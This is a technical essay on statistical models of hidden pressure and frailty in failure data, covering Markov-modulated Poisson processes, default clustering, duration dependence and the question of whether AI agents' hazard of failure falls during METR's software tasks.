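The Markov-modulated Poisson process is one of the simplest models in which pressure comes and goes. It has a hidden condition with a small number of states, and each state has its own failure rate. While the condition remains in one state, failures follow an ordinary Poisson process at that state's rate. The condition is a Markov chain, which means that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state, and not on how long it has lasted or what came before. Landon, Özekici and Soyer (2009), in *A Markov Modulated Poisson Model for Software Reliability*, write the probability of k failures by time t, given the path of the hidden condition, as

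P(N(t) = k | path) = e^(−A(t)) A(t)ᵏ / k!

where A(t) is the failure rate added up along the path. The hidden condition changes regardless of how many failures occur. Attackers who come back after a success would violate this assumption.

Exposure also varies, and unlike the hidden state it is usually known. In *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework*, Avanzi, Taylor and colleagues (2020) multiply the current state's rate by a known exposure γ(t) to get the intensity. Their data are daily motor insurance claims, where γ(t) can include the number of policies. They warn that leaving out known causes can confound conclusions about the hidden states. For example, if an AI service gets twice as many requests on weekdays and the log doesn't record this, a fitted model may well have a "pressed" state that runs from Monday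 to Friday.

Incident logs often contain daily counts instead of exact failure times. The matching model for such counts is a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden state can change once a day and determines the distribution of that day's count. Suppose an AI service has constant traffic and averages 2 failures on a calm day and 10 on a pressed day. In the equation with both causes, s(t) is then 1 on calm days and 5 on pressed days. If the state changes from calm to pressed with probability 0.05 per day and from pressed to calm with probability 0.25, calm spells last 20 days on average and pressed spells last 4.

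In the long run, moves into the pressed state must balance moves out of it. If p is the share of pressed days, then 0.05(1 − p) = 0.25p, so p = 1/6. The long-run mean is 2 × 5/6 + 10 × 1/6 = 3.33 failures a day. An operator who estimates the calm rate by dividing total failures by total days would get this mean and overstate the calm rate by two thirds.

The counts also vary more than Poisson counts. The daily variance is the mean, 3.33, plus the variance of the rate, 8 × 8 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 8.89, which gives 12.2. Pressed days come in runs, so the excess grows when the operator adds days together. A 30-day month has 100 expected failures and a standard deviation of about 38, compared with 10 for a Poisson process. The correlation between counts on neighbouring days is 0.51, and it shrinks by 30 per cent with each further day of separation. A fixed frailty also makes a unit's counts correlated,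 but that correlation does not fade with time.

Pressure that switches very quickly leaves no such trace. *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes* (Mandjes and Spreij, 2018) shows that as the hidden chain speeds up, the failure process approaches one whose intensity is the long-run average over the states. If the service in the illustration alternated between calm and pressed every few minutes, its daily counts would look like Poisson counts with a mean of 3.33, and the operator would have no reason to suspect pressure.

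### Estimating the state from the failures

Filtering means estimating the current state from the counts so far. Each day, it uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate with that day's count, then uses the transition probabilities to forecast the next day's state.

Suppose that the first day in the log has 7 failures. Before seeing the count, the operator gives the pressed state its long-run probability of 1/6, which is odds of 1 to 5. The Poisson probability of 7 failures is 0.0901 with a mean of 10 and 0.0034 with a mean of 2, a ratio of 26.2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 5.24 to 1, or a probability of 0.84. The forecast for the next day is

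0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.64

and the expected number of failures is 2 + 8 × 0.64 = 7.1.

For a day with n failures, the ratio is 5ⁿ × e⁻⁸. Each failure multiplies the odds of pressure by 5, because failures are five times as frequent under pressure. Each day also multiplies the odds by e⁻⁸, because a day under pressure has 8 more failures on average. The two effects roughly cancel at 5 failures. The table continues the example for three more days.

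| Day | Failures | Probability of pressure, forecast | After the day's count | Looking back from day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The last column shows smoothed estimates, which use later counts as well as earlier ones. On day 3 the operator could not tell from 4 failures after two bad days whether the pressure had ended. The quiet fourth day makes it likely that the pressure had ended by day 3. An operator deciding whether to restrict access has only the counts so far and therefore needs the filtered estimate. Smoothing is better for estimating failure rates from an old log.

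Pressure is much easier to detect with data from several deployments that share it. If a second deployment with the same rates also has 7 failures on day 1, the probability of pressure rises from 0.84 to 0.99. If it has only 2, the probability falls to 0.04. The 7 failures at the first deployment are then hard to explain, because a calm deployment has 7 or more on fewer than one day in 200. The operator should consider whether someone is attacking only that deployment, a possibility that a model with one shared state leaves out.

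### Fitting the model to a log

In practice the operator does not know the failure rates or the transition probabilities, but can estimate them using the likelihood, which the filter also provides. For each day, the filter gives the probability of the observed count given the earlier counts. The product of these probabilities over the whole log is the likelihood of the parameters.

Expectation-maximization, or EM, finds the parameters with the highest likelihood by repeating two steps. In the first, it takes the current parameters as correct and calculates the smoothed probability of each state on each day. In the second, it re-estimates the parameters, using those probabilities as weights. The new failure rate of a state is

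(sum of weight × failures) / (sum of weight × exposure)

and a new transition probability is the expected number of moves divided by the expected number of days from which such a move could have started. On the four days in the table, one round changes the pressed rate from 10 to 7.7 and the calm rate from 2 to 3.0. (Four days are of course far too few for a real fit.) No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may settle on a local peak, and it is therefore usual to start it from several different points. Long logs bring a numerical problem, because the product of so many probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store. Avanzi and colleagues, with more than half a million data points, rescale the calculation as it goes along.

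The Bayesian alternative produces a large sample of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. Landon and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given all the others. It first draws the hidden state at each failure time, then fills in the path between failures, and then draws new parameters given the complete path. The last step is easy because each state's new failure rate is drawn from a gamma distribution, calculated in the same way as for one unit's frailty but using the failures and time in that state. The sampler repeats these steps thousands of times, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each parameter is.

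The analyst must also choose the number of states. A model with K states has K² parameters, so going from two states to three raises the number from 4 to 9. A model with more states always fits at least as well, so the best fit alone can't settle the choice. Landon and colleagues compare marginal likelihoods, which average the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters and thereby penalise parameters that do little to improve the fit. The result depends on the priors, and very wide priors tend to favour fewer states. The chosen number is also not a reliable count of real conditions. If attacks build up gradually over two weeks, a model with fixed levels can only approximate the slope with steps, and a longer log will support more steps.

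The state names are arbitrary, so exchanging "state 1" and "state 2" throughout the model leaves the likelihood the same. A Bayesian sampler may make this exchange partway through its run, a problem called label switching. In the illustration, if the sampler spent half its time under each labelling, the average failure rate would be 6 for both states. A common remedy is to require state 1 to have the lowest rate. Landon and colleagues instead treat the state at the start of the record as known, which also fixes the labels.

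### What the lowest state measures

The fitted failure rate of the lowest state equals the system's intrinsic rate only if the log contains time at the reference level of pressure. In general, it is the intrinsic rate multiplied by the lowest value that s(t) reached during the log, and we cannot determine that value from failure counts alone. Suppose that automated attackers probe the service every day, so that s(t) never falls below 1.5. The calm rate of 2 failures a day then corresponds to an intrinsic rate of 1.33. A service with an intrinsic rate of 2 and calm days at the reference level would produce the same counts, however long the log.

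The rate in the lowest state can also be too low. Fewer people may notice and report failures over a holiday, and a log without exposure figures will show a quiet state whenever traffic drops. If the model has too few states, the lowest rate may instead be too high because it averages calm days with days under mild pressure. For example, a calm rate of 2 could come from equal numbers of days with a rate of 1 and days under mild pressure with a rate of 3.

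An operator can avoid part of the difficulty by treating ordinary background probing as the reference level. The failure rate in the lowest state is then the intrinsic rate by definition, but it applies only where the background is the same, and it will drift if probing becomes more common. To find the rate without any attacks, the operator needs data beyond the failure counts, such as a traffic record that shows when there were no attacks.

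### Hidden states in software testing

Software engineers have used these models mainly to follow a program through testing. According to Landon and colleagues, Özekici and Soyer were the first to apply a Markov-modulated Poisson process to software, in 2003. The changing condition in their model was the operational profile. They assumed that the engineer could observe it and that every repair worked. Landon and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their hidden state mainly represents the condition of the program, which repairs can improve or worsen.

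They fitted the model to a well-known data set that Musa collected, with 136 failures over 90,000 units of time. Two states fitted better than three. The program began in the state with the higher failure rate, and the probability that it had moved to the state with the lower rate rose from 0.36 at the 78th failure to 0.76 at the 79th and almost 1 by the 83rd. The program failed about 4.2 times per 1,000 units of time up to the 78th failure, at time 18,728, and about 0.8 times per 1,000 afterwards.

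Landon and colleagues conclude that debugging made the program more reliable. That is plausible for a program under repair, but the hidden state is only a level of the failure rate, and engineers have to interpret it using what they know about the project. A switch to easier test cases at time 19,000 could have produced the same record. The data also contain only one change of state. The estimated average stay in the first state, about 18,800 units, is based on that single change, and the estimated rate of return from the second state was practically zero because no return was detected. An AI operator with a year of daily logs but only two waves of attacks would have the same problem. The operator might be able to estimate the two failure rates well but would know little about how often attacks start.

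Other versions differ in when the state can change and what it affects. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, reviews models in which the state can change only at a failure, because that is when programmers make repairs. Durand and Gaudoin fitted such a model by EM, and Pievatolo, Ruggeri and Soyer by Bayesian sampling. In *NHPP models with Markov switching for software reliability*, Ravishanker, Liu and Ray (2008) use a hidden state to govern the rate at which defects are discovered, which also changes within each state. In a second model, a hidden chain governs how a given total of defects divides among types. This could be useful for AI logs, because a wave of attacks probably changes the kinds of failure as well as their number. In the illustration, a day with 5 failures is uninformative, but if 4 of them involve attempts to extract passwords, the operator has good reason to suspect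 pressure.

### A hidden factor without fixed levels

Pressure can also drift rather than jump between levels, and *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) models it this way. The units are firms, and the failures are corporate defaults, mostly bankruptcies and missed debt payments. The sample has 2,793 US public companies outside finance, observed monthly from 1979 to 2004, with 496 defaults in 402,434 firm-months.

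Economists call the hidden factor in this model "frailty", which invites confusion. Duffie and colleagues note that frailty in the earlier statistical literature is static, while theirs changes over time and affects all firms at once. It is therefore a form of pressure, and corresponds to s(t). The intensity of default for firm i is

λᵢ(t) = exp(β·xᵢ(t) + ηY(t))

The measured variables xᵢ(t) include the firm's stock return over the past year, the return of the whole market, the three-month interest rate and the "distance to default". The last of these measures how far a firm's assets exceed its debts, relative to how much the assets usually fluctuate. It is the strongest predictor, and a fall of one unit multiplies the default rate by about 3.3. The hidden factor Y(t) follows

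dY(t) = −κY(t) dt + dB(t)

where B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The term −κY(t) pulls the factor back towards zero, faster the further away it is. Zero is its long-run average, so it stands for normal conditions and not for the absence of pressure. Any other choice would only change the constant in the first equation.

Y(t) can take any value, so there is no short list of states to sum over. Duffie and colleagues combine the two fitting methods. Given the current parameters, a Gibbs sampler draws many possible paths of Y(t) that are consistent with the observed defaults. The maximization step of EM then finds the parameters that fit best on average over these paths.

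The estimate of η is 0.125 a month, so the hidden factor alone moves default rates by about 43 per cent in a typical year. The factor made defaults about three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995 for firms with the same measured variables. Twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor for including it was 22.6, and anything above 10 usually counts as very strong evidence.

The factor raises or lowers every firm's default rate together, so it hardly helps to predict which firms will default, but it does affect how many default in a bad period. For the 1,813 firms active in January 1998, Duffie and colleagues calculated the distribution of total defaults over the next five years under three assumptions, keeping each firm's own default probability the same in all three.

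| Hidden factor | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |
| Shared level at the start, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

The actual number of defaults was 195, which is bad but not extraordinary if the firms share one factor, and practically impossible if each firm has its own. About half of the difference between the first and last rows comes from not knowing the factor's level at the start. An AI company that assesses its deployments one at a time could likewise have an accurate failure rate for each and still badly underestimate the total failures in its worst month.

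Real-time estimates of the factor were less accurate than estimates that also used later data. The estimate for January 2000 was lower when it used only data up to that month than when it used data up to 2004, because the 2001 surge in defaults showed that conditions had already been worse than they seemed.

A hidden factor absorbs any cause of clustered failures that the model leaves out. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) had already found more clustering than the measured variables could explain, and named contagion between firms and a hidden common factor as possible causes. The later model by Duffie and colleagues did not include contagion. They checked whether the hidden factor came from assuming the wrong shape for the effect of distance to default, and found this unlikely. A model that used the previous year's default rate instead of the hidden factor still gave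 far too little probability to very good and very bad years.

Duffie and colleagues also tried adding a fixed, gamma-distributed multiplier for each firm, which is frailty in the sense of the previous section. They could not estimate its variance with useful precision because defaults are rare, the measured variables already explain much of the difference between firms, and a firm leaves the sample when it defaults, so no firm defaults repeatedly in the data. When they assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for the multiplier, the estimated path of the common factor barely changed. The common factor is easier to estimate because hundreds of firms are exposed to it every month.

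How long the hidden pressure lasts is much less certain. Duffie and colleagues estimate κ at 0.018 a month, so half of a shock remains after a little over three years, but they describe this parameter as hard to estimate precisely. *Particle MCMC in forecasting frailty correlated default models with expert opinion* (Nguyen, 2023) fits a similar model, with more measured variables, to 2,432 US firms from 1980 to 2019, of which 412 defaulted. It estimates κ at 0.436 a month, so a shock halves in less than two months.

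Nguyen's coefficient on the hidden factor, 0.110, can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.125, because Nguyen also estimates the size of the random shocks, at 8.46, while Duffie and colleagues fix it at 1. Only the product of coefficient and shock size affects the default rates, and Nguyen's is about 0.93, more than seven times the earlier figure, although Nguyen describes the results as consistent. Both studies find a hidden factor that matters, but it drifts over years in the earlier study and jumps from month to month in Nguyen's. The different periods and variables may account for some of this. Even so, 25 years of monthly data on thousands of firms did not settle how long the pressure lasts, and most AI incident logs are far shorter.

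## When failure data can tell vulnerability from pressure

Suppose a company runs a single deployment of an AI assistant and sees 4 failures per 1,000 requests. If the baseline rate is 2 per 1,000, a frailty of 2 under a normal pressure of 1 explains this, and so does a frailty of 1 under a pressure of 2. The failure rate depends only on the product of frailty and pressure, so both explanations predict the same failures and a longer log can't distinguish them. Heckman and Taber make the same point about economists' models of the time until an event in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. Fixing the average frailty at 1 sets a scale for a fleet, but it doesn't help separate frailty from pressure in a deployment that has no others to compare it with.

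### Two versions over two weeks

Comparing units recovers part of the missing information. For example, a hypothetical company runs two versions of its assistant side by side and counts failures per 1,000 requests.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 40 |
| Version B | 5 | 20 |

Version A fails twice as often as B in both weeks, and both versions fail four times as often in week 2. These two ratios are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them, but the data can't determine the intrinsic rates or the pressure in either week. If week 1 was calm, the intrinsic rates are 10 and 5. If attackers had already doubled both rates in week 1, the intrinsic rates are 5 and 2.5, and the pressure rose from 2 to 8. To tell which is true, the company needs to know the pressure in at least one week, for example from a reference test run at a fixed, known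 pressure.

We can also use the four numbers to check the model. From A's rate in week 1 and the two ratios, the multiplicative equation predicts that B will have 20 failures per 1,000 in week 2, which matches the observed rate. If pressure instead added the same number of failures per 1,000 to each version, B's rate would have risen from 5 to 35.

Now suppose that A had gone from 10 to 80 while B still went from 5 to 20. A's rate would have risen eightfold and B's fourfold. An unrecorded change to its prompt may have made A worse, or attackers may have singled it out, perhaps because it was the weaker target. It's also possible that B improved during a week in which pressure rose eightfold. The log can't show which explanation is right. If a third version's rate rose fourfold, that would suggest that A is the unusual one, but it wouldn't explain why.

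Even when the pattern is regular, the ratios can have more than one explanation. Version A could be as robust as B but receive twice as many attacks every week. A fault in a tool that both versions use could raise both failure rates fourfold with no change in pressure. The company can call one ratio vulnerability and the other pressure only if it knows that both versions faced the same conditions and that neither version changed.

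Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If each version handled 1,000 requests a week and the counts are Poisson, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 3.2 for the ratio between versions and 2.3 to 7.0 for the ratio between weeks. If A reaches 80, the interval for its extra factor of 2 is 0.6 to 6.5, so the company could not be confident that A had behaved differently. More requests would narrow all these intervals but would not reduce the uncertainty about the intrinsic rates.

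### True and spurious time dependence

People who have been out of work for a long time find jobs at a lower rate than the newly unemployed. A long search may itself reduce a person's chances, which economists call true duration dependence. Or people with good prospects may find jobs first, leaving those with worse prospects still searching, which is spurious duration dependence. A falling failure rate in a fleet of AI deployments has the same two possible explanations.

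The group's survival curve cannot separate these explanations. In the fleet from the earlier illustration, the operator retires each deployment at its first serious failure, and a share 1/√(1 + 0.2t) is still working after t weeks. All three explanations in the table produce exactly this curve. The last column applies to a different kind of data, in which the operator repairs and restarts each deployment and records a second stretch of operation.

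| Explanation | Hazard at week t, for frailty 1 | Share lasting 10 weeks | Share lasting 10 weeks both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical deployments that improve | 0.1/(1 + 0.2t) | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Different deployments with constant hazards | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Different deployments that get worse | 0.02t | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The second row uses gamma frailty with a variance of 2. In the third row, frailty varies so widely that its distribution has no finite mean. The weakest deployments fail so early that their disappearance hides the deterioration of the rest.

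Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that analysts cannot distinguish the two kinds of duration dependence. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, proved that analysts can if they also observe something that affects the hazard. Suppose half the fleet runs a version that doubles the hazard. At launch, before any selection, the ratio between the two groups' failure rates is 2, the version's true effect. The ratio stays at 2 if the deployments within each group are identical, but if they differ, selection lowers it, to 1.2 by week 10 in the earlier illustration. The analyst can work out how much frailty varies from how fast the ratio falls, then subtract the effect of selection. Whatever change in the hazard remains is true time dependence.

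This works only if frailty is unrelated to the version and the version multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. A version whose defects cause failures mainly in the first weeks would produce the same falling ratio without any difference in frailty. The proof also assumes that frailty has a finite mean.

When frailty has no finite mean, the ratio at launch no longer equals the version's effect. In the third row of the table, a version that quadruples every deployment's hazard only doubles the group's failure rate at launch. The survival curves are the same as for a version that doubles a constant hazard. Heckman and Taber give the general rule. If a model fits, raising both the accumulated hazard and the effect of the observed variable to the same power above 1, and changing the frailty distribution to match, gives another model that also fits. If frailty has a finite mean in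 the first model, it has an infinite mean in all these alternatives, so assuming a finite mean picks out a single model. But Ridder and Woutersen (2002), in *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, point out that no one can test this assumption.

An AI deployment's frailty arguably must have a finite mean, because a deployment cannot fail more than once per request and its frailty therefore has an upper limit. But that limit can be too high to help much with estimation. With a baseline of one failure in 100,000 requests, the limit is 100,000 times the baseline, and a distribution that extends that far can look just like one with an infinite mean in any realistic sample. Heckman and Taber show that a model can be identifiable and still have no reliable estimator, because distributions with finite means can come arbitrarily close to one with an infinite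 mean. The analyst therefore also has to limit how heavy the tail may be.

Two other conditions can replace the finite mean. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, allow an infinite mean if the analyst knows how quickly very large frailties become rare. This is a strong assumption because frailty is not observed. In the 2003 version of their paper, Ridder and Woutersen instead assume that the baseline hazard is neither zero nor infinite near the start, which excludes the third row, where the hazard at launch is zero. Their condition is probably the easiest to defend for an AI service, because a deployment that handles real requests on its first day can also fail then.

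Heckman and Singer also prove that the analyst does not need observed variables if the baseline hazard belongs to a known family of curves, such as the Weibull, and the moments of the frailty distribution meet certain conditions. The answer then depends on which family the analyst chooses, as it did in the Medicare data on mortality.

Even an identifiable quantity may be hard to estimate. Heckman and Taber cite Ishwaran's result that, in a Weibull model with heavy-tailed frailty, the error in the estimated time dependence may shrink only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of units. At that rate, going from 1,000 units to a million only halves the error. Under Ridder and Woutersen's condition, an estimator exists whose error halves each time the number of units quadruples. In Heckman and Singer's simulations, a method that left the shape of the frailty distribution open estimated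 the time dependence and the effects of observed variables rather well, but it poorly estimated the frailty distribution, which an operator needs to know how much deployments differ.

### Variables that change at a known time

A stress that changes partway through the record is more useful than a fixed difference between units. Suppose the operator doubles the load on a random half of the fleet in week 5. Both halves have the same history up to then, so their survivors have the same distribution of frailty, and the ratio between their failure rates just after the change is the true effect of the load. Heckman and Taber present a proof by Honoré that frailty then need not have a finite mean, because the comparison starts from week 5 rather than launch. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019) reports a simulated example with a Weibull baseline and lognormal frailty, in which variables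 that changed over time helped to estimate the time dependence but a fixed variable did not.

The change in pressure must not be a response to failures. If the operator moves traffic away from deployments that keep failing, low load becomes a sign of high frailty, and the comparison can no longer separate the effect of load from that of frailty.

*Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (Bhagia, 2023) similarly uses the length of notice that workers receive before a layoff. Its key assumption is that notice length affects a worker's chance of finding a job only in the first period. Groups with different notice lengths lose different numbers of easily employed people in that period, and any later difference between their rates of leaving unemployment must come from this selection. An AI operator could try the same method by restricting some deployments during launch week only.

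Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, find that when analysts leave frailty out of the model, the estimated baseline hazard rises less, or falls more, than the true one. The estimated effects of observed variables are also too small, so an operator who ignores frailty may underestimate the harm from server load.

These results measure time from each unit's own start. If all deployments launch on the same day, a wave of attacks in week 10 looks the same as a weakness that appears after ten weeks of use. Staggered launches help separate the two, since an attack wave raises failures in the same calendar week for deployments of every age. But if newer deployments may also differ in frailty from older ones, a steady upward trend could still come from ageing deployments, growing pressure or both.

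### Why repeated failures help

A single failure after two weeks may mean that the deployment was weak or that it was unlucky. If the operator repairs it and it fails again after two weeks, weakness becomes more likely. If all deployments in a fleet were identical, the time to the first failure would not predict the time from repair to the second. Any association between the two times therefore measures how much frailty varies.

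Explanations that fit single stretches equally well give different predictions for repeated stretches, as the last column of the table of three explanations shows. If deployments are identical, the probability that one lasts 10 weeks both times is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.33. If they differ, those that last the first time are stronger than average and more likely to last again, so the probability rises to 0.45 or 0.51.

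Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that two such stretches per unit are enough to identify both frailty and time dependence, with no condition on the mean or tail of the frailty distribution. The analyst needs no observed variables, and the baseline hazard may differ between the first stretch and the second. To see why, write h₁ and h₂ for the baseline hazards in the two stretches, and compare two kinds of unit. In one kind the first stretch ends at time t₁ and the second lasts past t₂. In the other, the first lasts past t₁ and the second ends at t₂. The accumulated hazard is the same in both cases, so selection on frailty is the same too, and the ratio of their frequencies is

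h₁(t₁) / h₂(t₂)

Frailty cancels out, much as pressure did in the ratio between versions A and B. Once the analyst knows the baseline hazards up to a common scale, they can work out the frailty distribution from the remaining association between stretches.

The result requires each unit to keep the same frailty and the first failure to leave the later hazard unchanged. A repair that fixes the underlying weakness violates these requirements, and so does contagion. If the time to the first failure affects the time from the first to the second, Honoré shows that the model can still be identified, but this again requires conditions like those of Elbers and Ridder.

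Repeated observations can also show that the multiplicative model is wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used pairs of observations from labour market and price data to test whether a hazard is a fixed individual multiplier times a common function of time, and rejected that model. Deployments that are weak against only one type of stress would not fit the model either.

### Does an AI agent's hazard fall during a task?

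Researchers who measure how long AI agents can work without failing have had this same argument over the past two years, using METR's results on software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's current set of 228 tasks. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and METR averages how long the successful attempts took. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against human time. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which this curve reaches 50 per cent.

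If the hazard is constant, as Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. It was about 50 per cent at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve mixed people of different ability. He warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also make an AI's hazard appear to fall.

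In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the data, modelling the probability of success on a task of length t as e^(−(t/c)^k). A shape k below 1 normally means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. Ord accepted the conclusion in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model's k was significantly below 1.

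METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull, and the two differ mainly at very high or very low success rates. Ord notes that the 99 per cent horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth as long as under METR's curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01 per cent would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. But even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether the hazard falls.

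Ruiqi Zhao proved this in November 2026. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets the steepness. If β is 1, this is the gamma frailty formula with a variance of 1 and a constant baseline hazard. A set of tasks with constant hazards of different sizes would produce the curve exactly. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards also produces the curve for every other β up to 1, and that the same is true of Weibull curves with a fitted shape up to 1.

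Rising hazards can also produce METR's curve. If every task has a Weibull hazard with shape k, and difficulty multiplies that hazard, some distribution of difficulty reproduces the curve whenever k is at least β. For a fitted Weibull curve, k only has to be at least the fitted shape. Given Hamilton's fitted shape of 0.6, k could be any value from 0.6 up, so the hazard on each task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53, below the whole range that Hamilton found for leading models.

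Another reason for doubt is that, in Nguyen and Fithian's fit, the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If this were a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth. It's much more natural to conclude that METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks.

### What repeated runs of a task add

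Repeated runs of the same task play the role of repeated failures of the same unit. Write the probability of success on a task of length t and difficulty Z as p = e^(−Z(t/c)^k). If two runs are independent given the task, both succeed with probability

p² = e^(−2Z(t/c)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/c)^k)

The right-hand side is the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Zhao averages over the tasks and obtains

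share of double successes at length t = share of single successes at length 2^(1/k) × t

With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If k is 2, they both succeed as often as a single run of a 1.4-hour task. For a curve with β = 0.8, the formula predicts that two runs at the 50 per cent horizon both succeed 33 per cent of the time if k is 0.8, 36 per cent if k is 1, and 43 per cent if k is 2, although the single-run curve is the same in all three cases. If the tasks differ so much that an agent always solves some of them and never solves the others, the figure rises to 50 per cent.

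The formula assumes that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length. To interpret k as the path of the hazard during a task, we also need what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. We normally can't test this with METR's data, because each task has only one length. If success falls as tasks get longer, we can always draw a single survival curve through the results, even if the longer tasks were harder from the first minute.

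Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but proportional to the square root of the task's total length. The accumulated hazard over a whole task then grows as length to the power 1.5, so repeated runs give k = 1.5. That estimate wrongly suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

### An experiment on the same steps in longer tasks

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at every step it multiplied the current number by a coefficient from one list and added a coefficient from the other. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains 8 times at each length.

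The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. It did better on the shorter version for 65 chains and on the longer version for 17, with 18 ties. Three other comparisons on the same model gave differences of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps.

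The length of the lists seems to be the main cause. In a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, giving the model lists for 48 steps but asking for only 24 answers accounted for 11.5 points, slightly more than the whole effect. Asking for 48 answers added only 1.3 points. An extra instruction in some of the prompts offset part of this. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the effect. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to Qwen's input, so a very long context is not the cause.

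The hazard also rose within these runs for at least some chains, though not necessarily for most. If an instance's hazard were constant, its chance of being correct through step 48 would be the square of its chance of being correct through step 24. In the first experiment, the actual share correct through step 48 was 49.5 percentage points lower than this prediction. This comparison does not depend on the prefix assumption, because it uses checkpoints within the same runs. When Zhao gave the model the correct number at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

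Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a rising error rate on an even simpler task. Their models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Most made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but after 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. To find out why, they replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share increased, so part of the decline was contagion from earlier mistakes. But accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors. Only this second decline bears on the hazard of a first error, because a run without errors has no mistakes to copy. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer, but both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering and still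 did worse on longer tasks.

Arithmetic chains and running totals are very different from software projects, and nobody has yet shown that METR's longer tasks are harder from the start. It seems plausible that they are, because a task that takes a person eight hours often comes with more files and longer instructions than one that takes ten minutes.

### METR's repeated runs

Zhao then applied the repeated-run formula to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The method estimates 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely above 1, so they provided no evidence of a falling hazard.

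For some of the most capable models, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. In the older release, all five models with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 100 minutes have intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5, for example, has an estimate of 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a k of about 3.3. The results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of its ten most capable models have intervals below 1 in the basic analysis, but none do when Zhao uses only tasks whose human times METR measured rather than estimated.

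The runs may also be less independent than the formula requires. Runs launched together can share an infrastructure problem, which makes them agree more often and biases the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The five older results held. In the newer release, only five models had enough such pairs, and three of these had intervals below 1. A direct test for correlation within batches was inconclusive, but in simulations it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13 per cent of the time. Random error in the human times probably has the opposite effect, making a rising hazard harder to find.

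An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, independently reached similar estimates. Even so, a high k may only mean that longer tasks are harder from the start, as they were in the arithmetic experiment. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that METR's curves show a falling hazard, but not to establish that the hazard rises. The hazard could still be constant within each task, as Ord originally proposed, if longer tasks have harder steps.

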